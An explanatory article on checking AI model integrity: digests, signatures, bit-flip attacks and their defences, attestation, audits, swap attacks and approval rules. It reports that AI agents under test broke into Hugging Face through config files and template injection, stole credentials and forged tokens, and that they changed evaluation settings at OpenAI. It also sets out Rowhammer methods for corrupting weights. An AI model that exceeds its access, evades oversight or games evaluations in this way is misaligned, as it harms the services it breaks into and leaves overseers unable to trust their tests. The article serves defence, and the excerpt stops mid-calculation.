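Some download programs compare digests automatically. Git LFS, a Git extension for large files, replaces each large file in the repository with a small pointer containing the file's size and SHA-256 digest. After downloading the file, Git LFS checks it against that digest. Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, similarly checks downloads against a manifest. Like a digest on a download page, these checks catch damaged files but do not stop someone who can change both the files and the digests at the source.

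IBM tells users to fetch all the large files with Git LFS before verifying a Granite model. If they skip this, the folder may contain pointer files instead of weights, and the signature check will fail even though nobody has attacked the model.

An inference server, the program that runs a model and answers users' requests, typically opens whatever files are in the folder it is given. When Sigstore released version 1.0 of the signing tool, it proposed building signing into machine-learning software such as PyTorch, so that saving a model would also sign it. It also suggested that model hubs verify signatures on upload and display the result, so that users could either check the signatures themselves or trust the hub.

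Trusting the hub is convenient and would catch a false model that an outsider uploads under a publisher's name, but it gives no protection if somebody breaks into the hub. An operator who wants to block unverified models should therefore put the verification command in the server's startup script and have the script stop if the signature is invalid or missing.

### How long does hashing take?

The tool has to read and hash every byte, which might seem impractical for the largest models. A modern processor core with built-in instructions for SHA-256 can hash roughly 2 GB a second. A model of 1 TB, or 1,000 GB, therefore takes one core

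1,000 / 2 = 500 seconds

or a little over eight minutes. SHA-256 must process the bytes of a file in order, so a second core cannot help with the same file. But publishers usually split large models into many files, and eight cores can each hash a different one. That cuts the time to about 63 seconds, provided the storage can supply 16 GB a second.

If S is the size of the model, n the number of cores, h the speed of each core and d the speed of the storage, the time is

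T = S / min(n × h, d)

NVIDIA's catalogue lists a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model at 131.43 GB. At these speeds, the times would be:

| Model | One core | Eight cores, storage at 16 GB/s | Eight cores, storage at 5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 131.43 GB | 66 seconds | 8 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 1 TB model | 500 seconds | 63 seconds | 200 seconds |

Extra cores make little difference when storage is slow, because two and a half cores would already keep up with storage that supplies 5 GB a second.

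Sigstore's tool can also divide a large file into shards and list a digest for each in the manifest, so several cores can hash the file at once. It includes BLAKE3, a newer hash function designed to split its input in this way.

These times are modest compared with the download time. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection carries at most 1.25 GB a second, so 1 TB takes at least 800 seconds to download, and one core can hash the data as it arrives.

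The check is harder to fit in at every start, when operators want the model running quickly. A server that verifies the files and then rereads them to load the model may take twice as long. An attacker could also change the files on disk between the two reads, as Bosch and Hudson did with a laptop's firmware. Hashing each piece as it enters memory avoids both problems, as long as the server uses that copy and waits for the whole check to pass before it answers requests.

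Hashing a random sample would be quicker than hashing the whole model but isn't a good substitute. If an operator divides the model into 1,000 pieces and checks ten of them, an attacker who has altered one piece has a 99% chance of going undetected. The tokenizer and chat template are so small that there is never a reason to skip them.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Publishers rely on hubs to store their files unaltered. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got deep inside the largest hub, Hugging Face, which believes they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July.

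The agents got in through settings files. A dataset on Hugging Face can include a configuration file that specifies where Hugging Face's servers should find the data. The agents uploaded one that pointed to files on the server, and the server returned its passwords and access tokens. They then used a Jinja2 template in another dataset's configuration to run their own code. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) explains that the server checked these files for web addresses that were not on an approved list and rejected them, but did not apply the list to files on its own disk.

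From there the agents collected more credentials. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they read 136 keys from a single store. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says they also took a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. With it they could forge tokens that the company's systems accepted because the signatures were valid. Delinea reports that the only recorded use of the forged tokens was to read the agents' own private datasets, and that Hugging Face has replaced the key.

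The most worrying discovery for users of the company's software was that the agents had gained write access to some of its source-code repositories. An intruder with that access can change a program's source and let the company's own build system compile and publish the result. The agents opened a pull request (a proposal to change code) to see how the build system would respond. Delinea says other controls blocked their attempt on the build system.

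Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 said that the company had verified its published packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run) and found them clean. According to noze, the later timeline adds that the packages and images matched their expected digests, and that a review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to the source code), branches or workflow changes.

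Dubach cautions that "no unauthorised package shipped" does not mean that nobody could have shipped one. He states the review's result more narrowly, as finding no unauthorised change that reached published software. That wording is easier to reconcile with the agents' pull request.

### What the matching digests prove

If the hash of a published image matches the reference value, the image is the one from which somebody computed that value. This is reassuring only if Hugging Face kept the reference value where the intruders could not have changed it, and they had administrator rights on several of its internal systems.

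| Source of the expected digests | What a match would show |
|---|---|
| The server that distributes the images, consulted after the intrusion | Very little, because its digest may simply describe whatever image it now holds |
| A build record that the intruders could edit | The image agrees with the record, but an intruder could have changed both |
| A copy made before 9 July on a machine that the intruders did not reach | Nobody has changed the older images since then |
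| A new build, on a clean machine, from source code that people have reviewed | The image contains what the reviewed code produces |

Digests recorded before 9 July would be strong evidence for older releases but could not cover releases made during the intrusion. For those, Hugging Face would have to examine the source code and rebuild the software, and the build would have to produce the same bytes each time.

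Hugging Face did not explain in its first disclosure how it had verified the images or where it kept the digests. The accounts of the timeline by noze, Dubach and Delinea do not identify where the digests were kept either, so an outsider cannot tell which row of the table applies. The claim may well be correct, but the matching digests alone provide little evidence beyond the company's word.

The review of the source code is better evidence, because Git makes it difficult to change old code secretly. Each commit's identifier is a digest that covers the files and the previous commit's identifier. Changing an old commit therefore changes the identifier of every later one, and the new identifiers would no longer match those in the copies on developers' own computers. An intruder could still add a new commit, but a reviewer could find it.

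The agents' behaviour also suggests that they did not tamper with the software. Delinea notes that they made every destructive request to the cloud service in a test mode that changes nothing, and Hugging Face found no sign that they wrote to the internal database they read. If they only wanted test answers, they had little reason to alter a published package. But motive is weaker evidence than a digest because it depends on how we interpret what the agents were trying to do.

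HiddenLayer provides some outside evidence. It recovered 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories, covering less than nine hours of the intrusion. The files included a change to a container image, whose purpose HiddenLayer could not determine, and configuration data showing how Hugging Face's systems created access tokens for source code. HiddenLayer does not claim that the agents altered any published image. Comparing existing images with protected digests would settle whether any were altered, so the finding makes it more important to know where the expected digests came from.

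The comparison covered Hugging Face's own software but not the models that other people store on its site. The company at first reported no evidence of tampering with those models. In a later summary, which Schneier quotes, it said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other models, datasets or packages. These statements rely on the company's own records and investigation, though outside forensic specialists assisted. In an analysis of the timeline, noze pointed out that no independent investigator had yet confirmed the findings.

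A publisher's signature lets a user check a model without relying on Hugging Face. Somebody in full control of the site could replace the weights of one of IBM's Granite models and delete its signature, but could not sign the new weights as IBM. A user who followed IBM's instructions for verifying the signature would see the check fail. The intruder's best option would be to restore an older model that IBM had signed.

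In June 2026, a month before the intrusion, Hugging Face introduced a feature that lets publishers upload models from an automated build system without storing a password-like token there. *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) explains that the site recognises the identity of the publisher's workflow instead. This leaves fewer tokens for an intruder to steal. But the feature only controls who may upload a model, so a user who downloads it still needs a signature to tell whether someone has changed the stored copy.

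Users who downloaded an unsigned model from Hugging Face during the intrusion can compare its digest with the digest of a copy downloaded before 9 July, or ask the publisher for a digest computed from the original files. Comparing it with the digest Hugging Face displays today would show only that their copy matches the one now hosted there.

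## Once a model is loaded, what shows that the right weights are running?

A signed manifest lets an operator check a model's files on disk. To run the model, the server copies the weights into memory, where they may stay for weeks. An attacker who changes them there does not touch the files, so a repeated signature check would still pass. Someone who uses the model over the internet can see only its answers, not the files or the memory.

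### How a few flipped bits can ruin a model

Operators often store each weight as an 8-bit whole number to save memory. The top bit counts for −128, and the other seven add up to a number from 0 to 127. If the top bit of the weight 5 (00000101) flips, the weight becomes −123 (10000101).

In a bit-flip attack, the attacker looks for the few bits that would do the most damage. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, from about 70% to 0.18% with ten flips. Nearly all the flips were in the top bits of weights close to zero. Random errors are much less harmful. When earlier researchers flipped 100 random bits, accuracy fell by less than 1%.

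Language models are just as fragile. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, flipped ten bits in the 8 billion weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 71% to 27%, where guessing gives 25%. Attacks of this kind turn the model's answers into repeated nonsense, which users would notice. SilentStriker, a stealthier attack, used 160 flips to lower the same model's score from 70% to 37% while its answers stayed fluent.

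Attackers can also aim for a particular mistake. Rahaman and colleagues tested a method that makes image networks misclassify one kind of object as another, and it succeeded at least 93% of the time.

These experiments changed the bits directly in software. An attacker without permission to write to the model's memory can use Rowhammer, which exploits a physical weakness in ordinary memory chips. The chips store each bit as a charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly activating one row makes cells in the neighbouring rows leak charge faster, until some of their bits flip. The attacker first searches their own memory for cells that flip easily. They then get the operating system to reuse that memory for the model's weights, and repeatedly activate the neighbouring rows.

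Vulnerable memory cells are rare, so an attacker who needs one exact bit to flip will usually fail. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this problem. It targets a few small tables of numbers that developers keep at higher precision even when the model's weights are 8-bit. A flip almost anywhere in these tables can do serious damage. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its weights.

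The researchers tested ten models, including four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. When they flipped the bits directly, at least 81.5% of runs on every model reduced its accuracy to chance, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. They then carried out the whole attack on an Intel computer with current software and memory with built-in protection against Rowhammer. A program without administrator rights, running on the same processor as the model, reduced all four language models to 25% on MMLU in the median run.

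That attack was on a computer's main memory. Large language models usually run from a graphics processor's own memory, so the result does not show how easily an attacker could do the same to a model in a data centre.

### A short signature for each group of weights

Hashing the weights repeatedly while the model runs would detect these changes, but it is too slow. A language model typically reads nearly all its weights to produce each token, or piece of text. If the weights take up 8 GB, a processor core that hashes 2 GB a second would need four seconds to check them for each token. Checking occasionally takes less computation, but Li and colleagues point out that attackers can time their bit flips to fall between checks.

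Li and colleagues proposed a much cheaper check, RADAR, which runs each time the processor fetches weights from memory. RADAR divides the 8-bit weights into groups of, for example, 512. It adds up the weights in each group to get a sum M, and keeps two bits:

S_A = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The researchers call the two bits a signature, but they are a very short checksum that involves no public keys. The processor compares the two bits with a pair computed before the model went into use.

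Flipping a top bit changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. Suppose a group's sum is 400:

| What the attacker flips | M | S_A | S_B | Does RADAR notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 1 | 1 | |
| One top bit, from 0 to 1 | 272 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Two top bits, both from 0 to 1 | 144 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Two top bits, one in each direction | 400 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Four top bits, all from 0 to 1 | −112 | 1 | 1 | No |

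Two bits have only four possible values, so a random change to a group leaves the signature the same about one time in four. If an attack changes n groups at random, the chance that none of the signatures changes is

(1/4)^n

For ten groups, that is about one in a million. But an attacker who knows the formula can flip one top bit up and another down in the same group, which leaves M unchanged. They can repeat this in as many groups as they like, and RADAR would miss the whole attack every time.

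To prevent this, RADAR uses a secret 16-bit key for each layer, which determines which weights to add and which to subtract. It also forms each group from weights scattered across the layer, and can keep the spacing secret, so an attacker has to guess which weights share a group. Even if they change two top bits in the same group, the changes cancel only half the time. But a 16-bit key has just 65,536 possible values, which would be far too few if an attacker could see the stored signatures and test guesses against them.

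In tests on ResNet-18 with ten bit flips per attack, RADAR detected 96.1% of the flips. It added less than 1% to the running time in a simulation, and its signatures took up 5.6 KB. At the same group size, a model with 8 billion weights would need about 4 MB. When RADAR finds an altered group, it sets all the group's weights to zero, which does little harm because most were already small. Zeroing the groups raised accuracy from 0.18% to about 61% with groups of 512, and to 66% with groups of 128.

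Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use an 8-bit hash for a whole layer instead. Their method takes the weights one byte at a time and updates the hash h with each byte x:

h_i = T[h_{i−1} ⊕ x_i]

The operation ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The table T lists each number from 0 to 255 once, in random order, so two different values of h stay different as long as the bytes that follow are the same. HASHTAG therefore detects every change to a single weight. If several weights change, a later change has a 1 in 256 chance of undoing the effect of an earlier one.

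An attacker who knew T and the order of the weights could work out that later change. Suppose the first flip turns h_{n−1} into h′_{n−1}. Replacing the next byte, x_n, with

x′_n = x_n ⊕ h_{n−1} ⊕ h′_{n−1}

restores the original hash. HASHTAG therefore keeps the order secret.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that HASHTAG detected every attack they tried with no false alarms, using less than 1.3 KB of storage and adding under 1% to running time. It checked only the most sensitive layers, in some cases just one. But the attack in their tests always targeted the most damaging bits, which tend to be in those layers. An attacker who knew which layers HASHTAG checked could flip bits in the others, although doing the same damage would probably take more flips.

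### Where the signatures are kept

RADAR and HASHTAG both keep their signatures and secrets in memory on the processor chip, on the assumption that an attacker using Rowhammer cannot reach it. If the attacker could reach it, the signatures would be no safer than the weights. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepNcode* that one extra flip, in the stored checksum, would defeat RADAR. In the example above, flipping one top bit changes S_B from 1 to 0, so the attacker would also flip the stored S_B to 0.

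Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that bits in their secrets would be hard for an attacker to flip even in ordinary memory, because the secrets take up less than 5 KB. Earlier researchers made a similar argument about the small tables that Abumandour and colleagues later attacked. Almost any flip in those tables helped the attacker, whereas forging a signature requires changing particular bits, and a stray flip would only set off a false alarm. Storing the secrets on-chip is still safer than keeping them in ordinary memory.

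RADAR computes its signatures from the 8-bit weights, so it would not detect a flip in a small table stored at higher precision. This should be easy to fix, because the tables are tiny. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the tables that keep the size of the numbers steady from layer to layer take up about 1 MB, which one core can hash with SHA-256 in half a millisecond.

### SANAI: repairing weights with hidden parity

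SANAI, which Rahaman and colleagues published in November 2026, uses an error-correcting code and needs no separate store of signatures. The code adds extra bits, called parity bits, that let a computer find and repair errors. For language models, SANAI divides the weights in the most sensitive layers, up to 40% of all weights, into groups of 12. It protects the top four bits of each weight, or 48 bits per group, with 88 parity bits, which can repair any 12 wrong bits in the group.

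SANAI hides the parity in the lowest bits of weights in layers where small changes make little difference, so the model does not get larger. A secret key determines how to read the parity and which weights share a group.

Scattering the weights in this way stops an attacker from overloading one group with errors. In a test on ResNet-18 with a weaker code, Rahaman and colleagues made the same 500 flips twice. When each group consisted of neighbouring weights, 22 groups had more errors than the code could repair, and accuracy fell to 10%. When they used the key to scatter the weights, no group was overloaded and accuracy was 94.9%, almost the same as before the attack.

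Many attacks on language models flip only the top bits of weights. A group of 12 weights has 12 top bits, and SANAI's code can repair 12 errors per group, so it can undo any number of these flips in the layers it protects.

| Model | Bits flipped | MMLU score after the attack | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 26 | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | 25.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10 | 27.0% | 71.0% |
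| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,174,405 | 23.6% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (SilentStriker) | 160 | 37.0% | 70.0% |

In each case, the repair restored the model's original score. But SANAI can do this only if it protects the layers under attack. When it covered 20% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack hit an unprotected layer and the repair had no effect. At 30% coverage, the same attack failed completely.

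SANAI also performs worse when errors are spread across the protected layers at random. With 6% of the bits wrong, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.9%, compared with 77.9% normally and about 25% without protection. Rahaman and colleagues say this is because SANAI had to store some of the parity in the damaged layers in this test.

### Why SANAI offers no cryptographic guarantee

Rahaman and colleagues describe SANAI as fault tolerance with "lightweight access control" and say they do not claim a cryptographic guarantee. With a good authentication code, an attacker without the key has no practical way to make a change that passes the check. An error-correcting code is guaranteed to handle only a limited number of errors per block. If a block contains more, the code may change the weights to the wrong values without warning. In the researchers' test of a version that made corrections in hardware, this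 happened to almost half the blocks that were one error over the limit.

Rahaman and colleagues designed a small circuit that checks weights on their way to the processor. To stop an attacker from altering the weights and writing matching parity, the circuit disguises the parity with a stream of bits generated from a secret in the chip's fuses. This is weaker than using a cryptographic key, because the generator has only 20 bits of internal state and anyone who sees about 40 bits of its output can predict the rest.

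The researchers say an attacker would also need values that the chip doesn't expose. This seems too optimistic for their main design if the attacker can read the protected weights. The attacker could then compute the correct parity from the weights with a public formula and compare it with the stored bits to recover the stream. The researchers acknowledge that a proper cipher would prevent this but would need a larger circuit.

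The circuit only raises a flag, so the model keeps running unless other software acts on the warning. It raised the flag on every test image when the researchers loaded weights without hidden parity, which suggests that it would also catch someone who simply replaced the model.

### Why the answers alone are not enough

Run-time checks help the operator, but a remote user sees only the model's answers. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) shows that the user cannot tell from those answers whether an unusual preference comes from the weights or from something the operator added.

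For each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, and the server converts the scores into probabilities before choosing one. Suppose a model would recommend product A 40% of the time and product B 60% of the time. An operator paid to promote A can add 0.41 to A's score and subtract 0.41 from B's. Since e^0.41 is about 1.5, the probabilities become

A: 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6

B: 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4

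The weights have not changed, but users now see A recommended 60% of the time. A different model with unmanipulated settings could give exactly the same answers. Camargo proves that an operator can produce any set of probabilities in this way, provided the original model gives each desired token a nonzero probability. Hidden system prompts and changes to the sampling settings, which control how the server chooses each token, can have similar effects. A user who wants to know what is running therefore needs evidence from inside the server.

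### Attesting the weights that a server loads

Remote attestation can supply this evidence. The usual measurements cover the server's software, and Imamura sketches how to extend them to the weights:

1. The processor measures the protected virtual machine as it starts, and the operating system logs the digest of the program that runs the model.
2. That program computes the digest of the weights as it loads them.
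3. It puts the digest in the signed attestation report or in the log that the report covers.
4. The user's verifier checks the report and compares the program's digest with one built from its public source code. It then compares the weights' digest with the expected value.

A program, rather than the hardware, computes the digest of the weights. The verifier trusts this digest because it has confirmed which program computed it and can read that program's source code. If someone altered the program to report a false digest, the program's own digest would change.

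A verifier can take the expected value from a publisher's signed manifest if the weights are public. If they are secret, the user has to rely on the developer's digest. The user could also ask for the kind of signed test result that Imamura proposes for secret programs, such as a score for resistance to malicious prompts.

Several links in this chain still depend on trust:

| Link | What the user has to assume |
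|---|---|
| Processor | Nobody has extracted its attestation key or forged its report |
| Program that runs the model | It hashes the same copy of the weights that it uses and does not switch to another |
| Graphics processor | It receives the weights unaltered and runs those |
| Expected digest | Whoever supplied it chose the right weights |
| Memory | Nothing has changed the weights since the program hashed them |

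Bit-flip attacks threaten the last assumption. The program hashes the weights only once, as it loads them, so a bit flipped later does not change the attested digest.

Imamura's design works for any kind of data, including an application's configuration, so the same program could report digests of the system prompt and sampling settings, as long as its code ensures that it uses no other prompt or settings. A digest taken at start-up does not cover a new system prompt that an operator sends with a later request.

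### IMMACULATE: a published commitment and random audits

Many companies run models on hardware that does not support attestation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing a small sample of answers instead. The audit is mainly meant to catch companies that save money by secretly running a smaller model or storing the weights less precisely than they claim.

The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its full-precision model, a digest computed from both the weights and a secret random number. The commitment keeps the weights hidden but prevents the company from changing its claim later. With each answer, the company also sends a commitment to the scores it used to choose each token. The auditor sends questions that look like any other customer's and asks for proof only after receiving the answers.

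To produce this proof, the company runs the question again on the committed model. The probabilities may not match exactly, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently between runs. A tiny difference could also change one token and, with it, the rest of the answer. The second run therefore follows the tokens in the original answer, and the proof shows how much the two runs' probabilities differed at each step.

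Rounding alone rarely produces a large gap. With LLaMA3-70B, the probabilities differed by more than 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the company ran the model it claimed, at 1.7% when it stored the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, and at 11% when it substituted a model with 8 billion weights.

The auditor flags an answer if too many of its steps have large gaps. With the threshold set to flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, IMMACULATE caught 42% to 99% of answers from substituted models but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from models with reduced precision. Guo and colleagues tested only a few thousand answers, so they extrapolated the false-alarm rate.

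Even a low detection rate is enough if the auditor asks many questions. If a company cheats on a share α of requests, and the auditor catches each cheat with probability p, the chance that N audits all miss is

(1 − α × p)^N

If a company cheats on 10% of requests and an audit has a 1% chance of catching each cheated request, 3,000 audits reduce the company's chance of escaping detection to 5%. To avoid accusing an honest company, Guo and colleagues would tolerate three flagged answers a day. They calculate that 3,000 audits a day would still have at least a 30% chance of exposing the cheating company each day. Its chance of escaping for a month would then be at most 0.7^30, or about 1 in 44,000.

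Recording the scores slowed the servers by 0.3% to 1.0%. Proving an answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it. At 400 times, 3,000 proofs take as long as 1.2 million ordinary answers. That is about 0.1% of a day's work for a service that handles a billion requests a day, but twelve days' work for one that handles 100,000, so a small company could run far fewer audits.

Guo and colleagues say that IMMACULATE needs no trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside Intel TDX, one of the protected environments for which researchers have forged attestation reports. Purely mathematical proofs would avoid this dependence but require much more computation.

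IMMACULATE is also a poor defence against a targeted attack. It assumes that the company cheats on at least 10% of requests and cannot tell the auditor from other customers. A company that gave a backdoored model to one customer would never show that model to the auditor. Random questions also would not reliably expose a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, because the altered model could give almost the same scores on everything else.

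The proof covers part of the deployment configuration. It shows that each token follows from the recorded scores under the agreed sampling method, so a company cannot secretly change the sampling settings for an audited answer. But Guo and colleagues define honest behaviour as running the committed model on the customer's own question. A company that adds a system prompt would have to commit to the prompt too, or its honest answers could seem to come from a different model.

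### AEX: signing a request and its answer

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) deals with the simpler problem that customers often reach a model through other companies. It cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models and appeared in 187 research papers. Almost 46% of the endpoints the auditors tested failed a check of the model's identity.

With AEX, the company that runs the model signs a digest of the customer's request together with a digest of the model's answer. The customer's software recomputes both digests and checks the signature. A reseller that alters the answer, or sends the request to a cheaper model, cannot produce the company's signature. As with signed models, the customer must decide in advance whose signature to accept.

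Some intermediaries have good reasons to change a request, for example to add a tracking number, so a customer can choose which parts the signature must cover. If a chosen part is missing from the request, the signature records its absence, so nobody can add it unnoticed. An intermediary that rewrites a covered part has to sign a receipt for the change. A customer can also require a signature, in which case a service that cannot provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

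Guan states that AEX does not prove which weights produced an answer or that there was no hidden prompt. If a customer asks for a particular temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, the signature shows that the request reached the signer with that value, but not that the server used it. The signature can also cover a system prompt that the customer sends, but it does not rule out another that the company adds.

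| | Attested digest of the weights | IMMACULATE | AEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Identified when the program loads them | Checked by sampling, mainly for widespread cheating | Not covered |
| System prompt | Covered if the program reports it | Covered only if the company commits to it | Only what the customer sends |
| Sampling settings | Covered if the program reports them | Checked in audited answers | Only the values requested |

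These methods can work together. Guan suggests that the signing key for AEX could belong to a program in a protected environment. If that program also attested to its weights, system prompt and sampling settings, a customer could link a particular answer to all three. If a bit flipped after loading, every digest and signature would still be valid, so the server would also need a run-time check like RADAR or SANAI.

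## Who can change the approved weights and settings inside an AI developer?

A customer who receives an attested digest of a secret model's weights has to ask the developer which digest to expect. That reference value is a record of what somebody at the developer approved, such as a particular set of weights with a particular system prompt and sampling settings. Attestation gives little protection against an attacker who can rewrite this record, or who can alter the model before the developer makes the record.

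Many people and programs may be able to change the approved weights and settings. Engineers need access to the weights to do their work. A build system, the automated software that packages a model for release, often computes the digests, so whoever controls it can have it hash an altered file and record the result as approved. Developers also give AI agents accounts for writing code and running experiments. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists insiders and misaligned AI agents among the likely attackers, along with foreign states and terrorist groups. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls, justify unusual access and influence the reviews that should catch them.

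In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi's *AI #195*. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was placing further controls on access to model weights.

Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably lack the intelligence and independence to tamper with a successor's training. The events at OpenAI make that less reassuring, because approvers rely on evaluations when deciding whether a model is fit for release. A developer should restrict what an agent's account can change or approve at least as strictly as it restricts an employee's account.

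### Swap attacks

In a swap attack, the attacker replaces the approved item with one prepared in advance. Dave Banerjee, who wrote the IAPS report with Onni Aarne, also describes the attack in an essay. The attacker trains a poisoned model on their own computers, then uses access to the developer's deployment servers to replace the real model with it. Banerjee points out that this bypasses every protection on the training data, because the poison was never in the developer's data.

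Banerjee and Aarne add that an attacker could swap the system prompt. A malicious prompt could contain the password for a backdoor already in the weights, which would activate the backdoor in every conversation. They also describe an attacker substituting a less accurate program for the one that filters poisoned text out of the training data.

An attacker could also target a document that guides training. Some developers write a description of how a model should behave and have a second model grade the first model's answers against that description. If an attacker inserts a sentence that favours one company, the grades shift in that company's favour, and training produces weights that make the model favour it. The developer would then sign those weights without knowing about the change.

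| What the attacker replaces | Record that would expose the swap | Who might be able to alter that record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on a server | Signed digest of the approved weights | Staff who run the release system and can use its signing key |
| System prompt | Approved text, compared with the text the server is using | Anyone who can edit the stored prompts without review |
| Document that guides training | Digest of the approved document, compared with the copy that each training run loads | Researchers who start training runs or maintain the training code |
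| Data filter | Digest of the approved filter program | The team that maintains the filter |

For the data filter, Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting samples that a working filter should catch and checking whether any get through. An insider who knows which samples these are could write a bad filter that still catches them, so the people who maintain the filter should not choose the samples.

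Weights are harder to check during training because every step changes them, so there is no fixed digest to compare them with. A developer could record a digest after each step, which would take up only 3.2 MB for 100,000 steps. But an auditor can't tell from a digest alone whether the weights were altered before it was recorded. To find out whether a step was genuine, the auditor has to repeat it from the previous weights with the same data and check whether the resulting weights have the recorded digest.

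Saving a 1 TB model after each of the 100,000 training steps would take 100,000 TB of storage, which Banerjee and Aarne expect to be a major bottleneck. Training is also not normally deterministic, so repeating it honestly can produce slightly different weights and a completely different digest. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs that an auditor could reproduce exactly.

Until then, the copies of the weights that developers save periodically offer some protection against crude tampering. Developers usually also record the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, with each copy. Adding random noise to the weights raises the loss sharply, but Banerjee would not be surprised if developers were moving too fast to check it.

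### The change to Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025, somebody bypassed the AI company xAI's review process for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. The unauthorised change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directed Grok's reply account on the social network X to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa when users asked about something else.

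An unauthorised person changed Grok's system prompt. Users noticed the problem, and it stopped after a few hours. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* observes that xAI did not explain how this person had such extensive access, or why the company missed the change at first. A digest of Grok's weights would not have detected the change, because it was made to the prompt.

It was the second such incident that year. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

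After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. According to IT-Online, the company also promised to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to have a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed. Only the checks would stop an unapproved prompt from reaching users, while the other measures would help people notice it afterwards.

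In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, which xAI blamed on text in the system prompt, including a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the history of the prompts xAI published on GitHub. xAI was updating the GitHub copy by hand, and Willison suggested that it automate the updates so that they happened whenever a new prompt went into use.

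xAI has kept publishing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that the company regularly released the full prompts for several Grok products, including the account on X. It found no such transparency for the leading models of Google DeepMind and Meta, so xAI was more open than some of its larger competitors.

Publication still gives outsiders only half of the comparison they need, which is

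H(prompt in use) = H(published prompt)

Anyone can compute the right-hand side, but only xAI can see the prompt in use. Automatic updates would prevent careless omissions, but they might not expose an insider who can change the prompt on the server without going through the publishing system.

Asking the model for its prompt is not a reliable check either. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, it replied that it could not show the prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction, then thought it might be a display fault. Grok 4 Heavy did give another user a prompt, but Willison noted it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search. An attested digest of the prompt would be much better evidence.

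### Two approvals out of three

A review process is easy to bypass if the person who writes a change can also deploy it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that several people authorise each deployment, and that someone independently verify that the deployed model matches the approved one. Signatures let a server enforce this rule.

Suppose Amina, Ben and Carla are approvers, each with a private key on a separate device, and the company requires signatures from any two of them. An engineer, Dan, proposes a release but has no approval key. His proposal comes with a manifest R, which lists the digests of the weights, system prompt, chat template and other settings, and gives a version number v. The server loads the release only if

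at least two approvers have signed R AND every digest matches AND v ≥ m

where m is the minimum version, which prevents rollback.

| Who is dishonest | What they try | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | Changes the system prompt after the approvers sign | The prompt's digest no longer matches R, so the server refuses it |
| Amina | Signs a poisoned model alone | R has one signature, so the server refuses it |
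| Amina and Ben | Sign a poisoned model together | The server accepts it without Carla |
| Amina and Ben | Sign a new list of approvers that leaves Carla out | This works if two signatures are enough to change the list |

Two colluding approvers can therefore release whatever they like, and the signatures will be valid. If they can also change the list of approvers, they can shut Carla out of every later decision. The company can prevent that by requiring all three approvers, or a separate group, to sign any change to the list. It can also notify Carla of each approval and make the server wait a day before it loads the release, so that she has time to object.

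Requiring all three signatures for every release would stop Amina and Ben, but then any one approver could block a release by refusing to sign or by going on holiday. Suppose that each approver has a 2% chance of turning dishonest or losing control of their key in a given year, that each is unavailable 5% of the time, and that these events are independent. If p is the 2% chance, the chance that at least two approvers are compromised is

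3p²(1 − p) + p³

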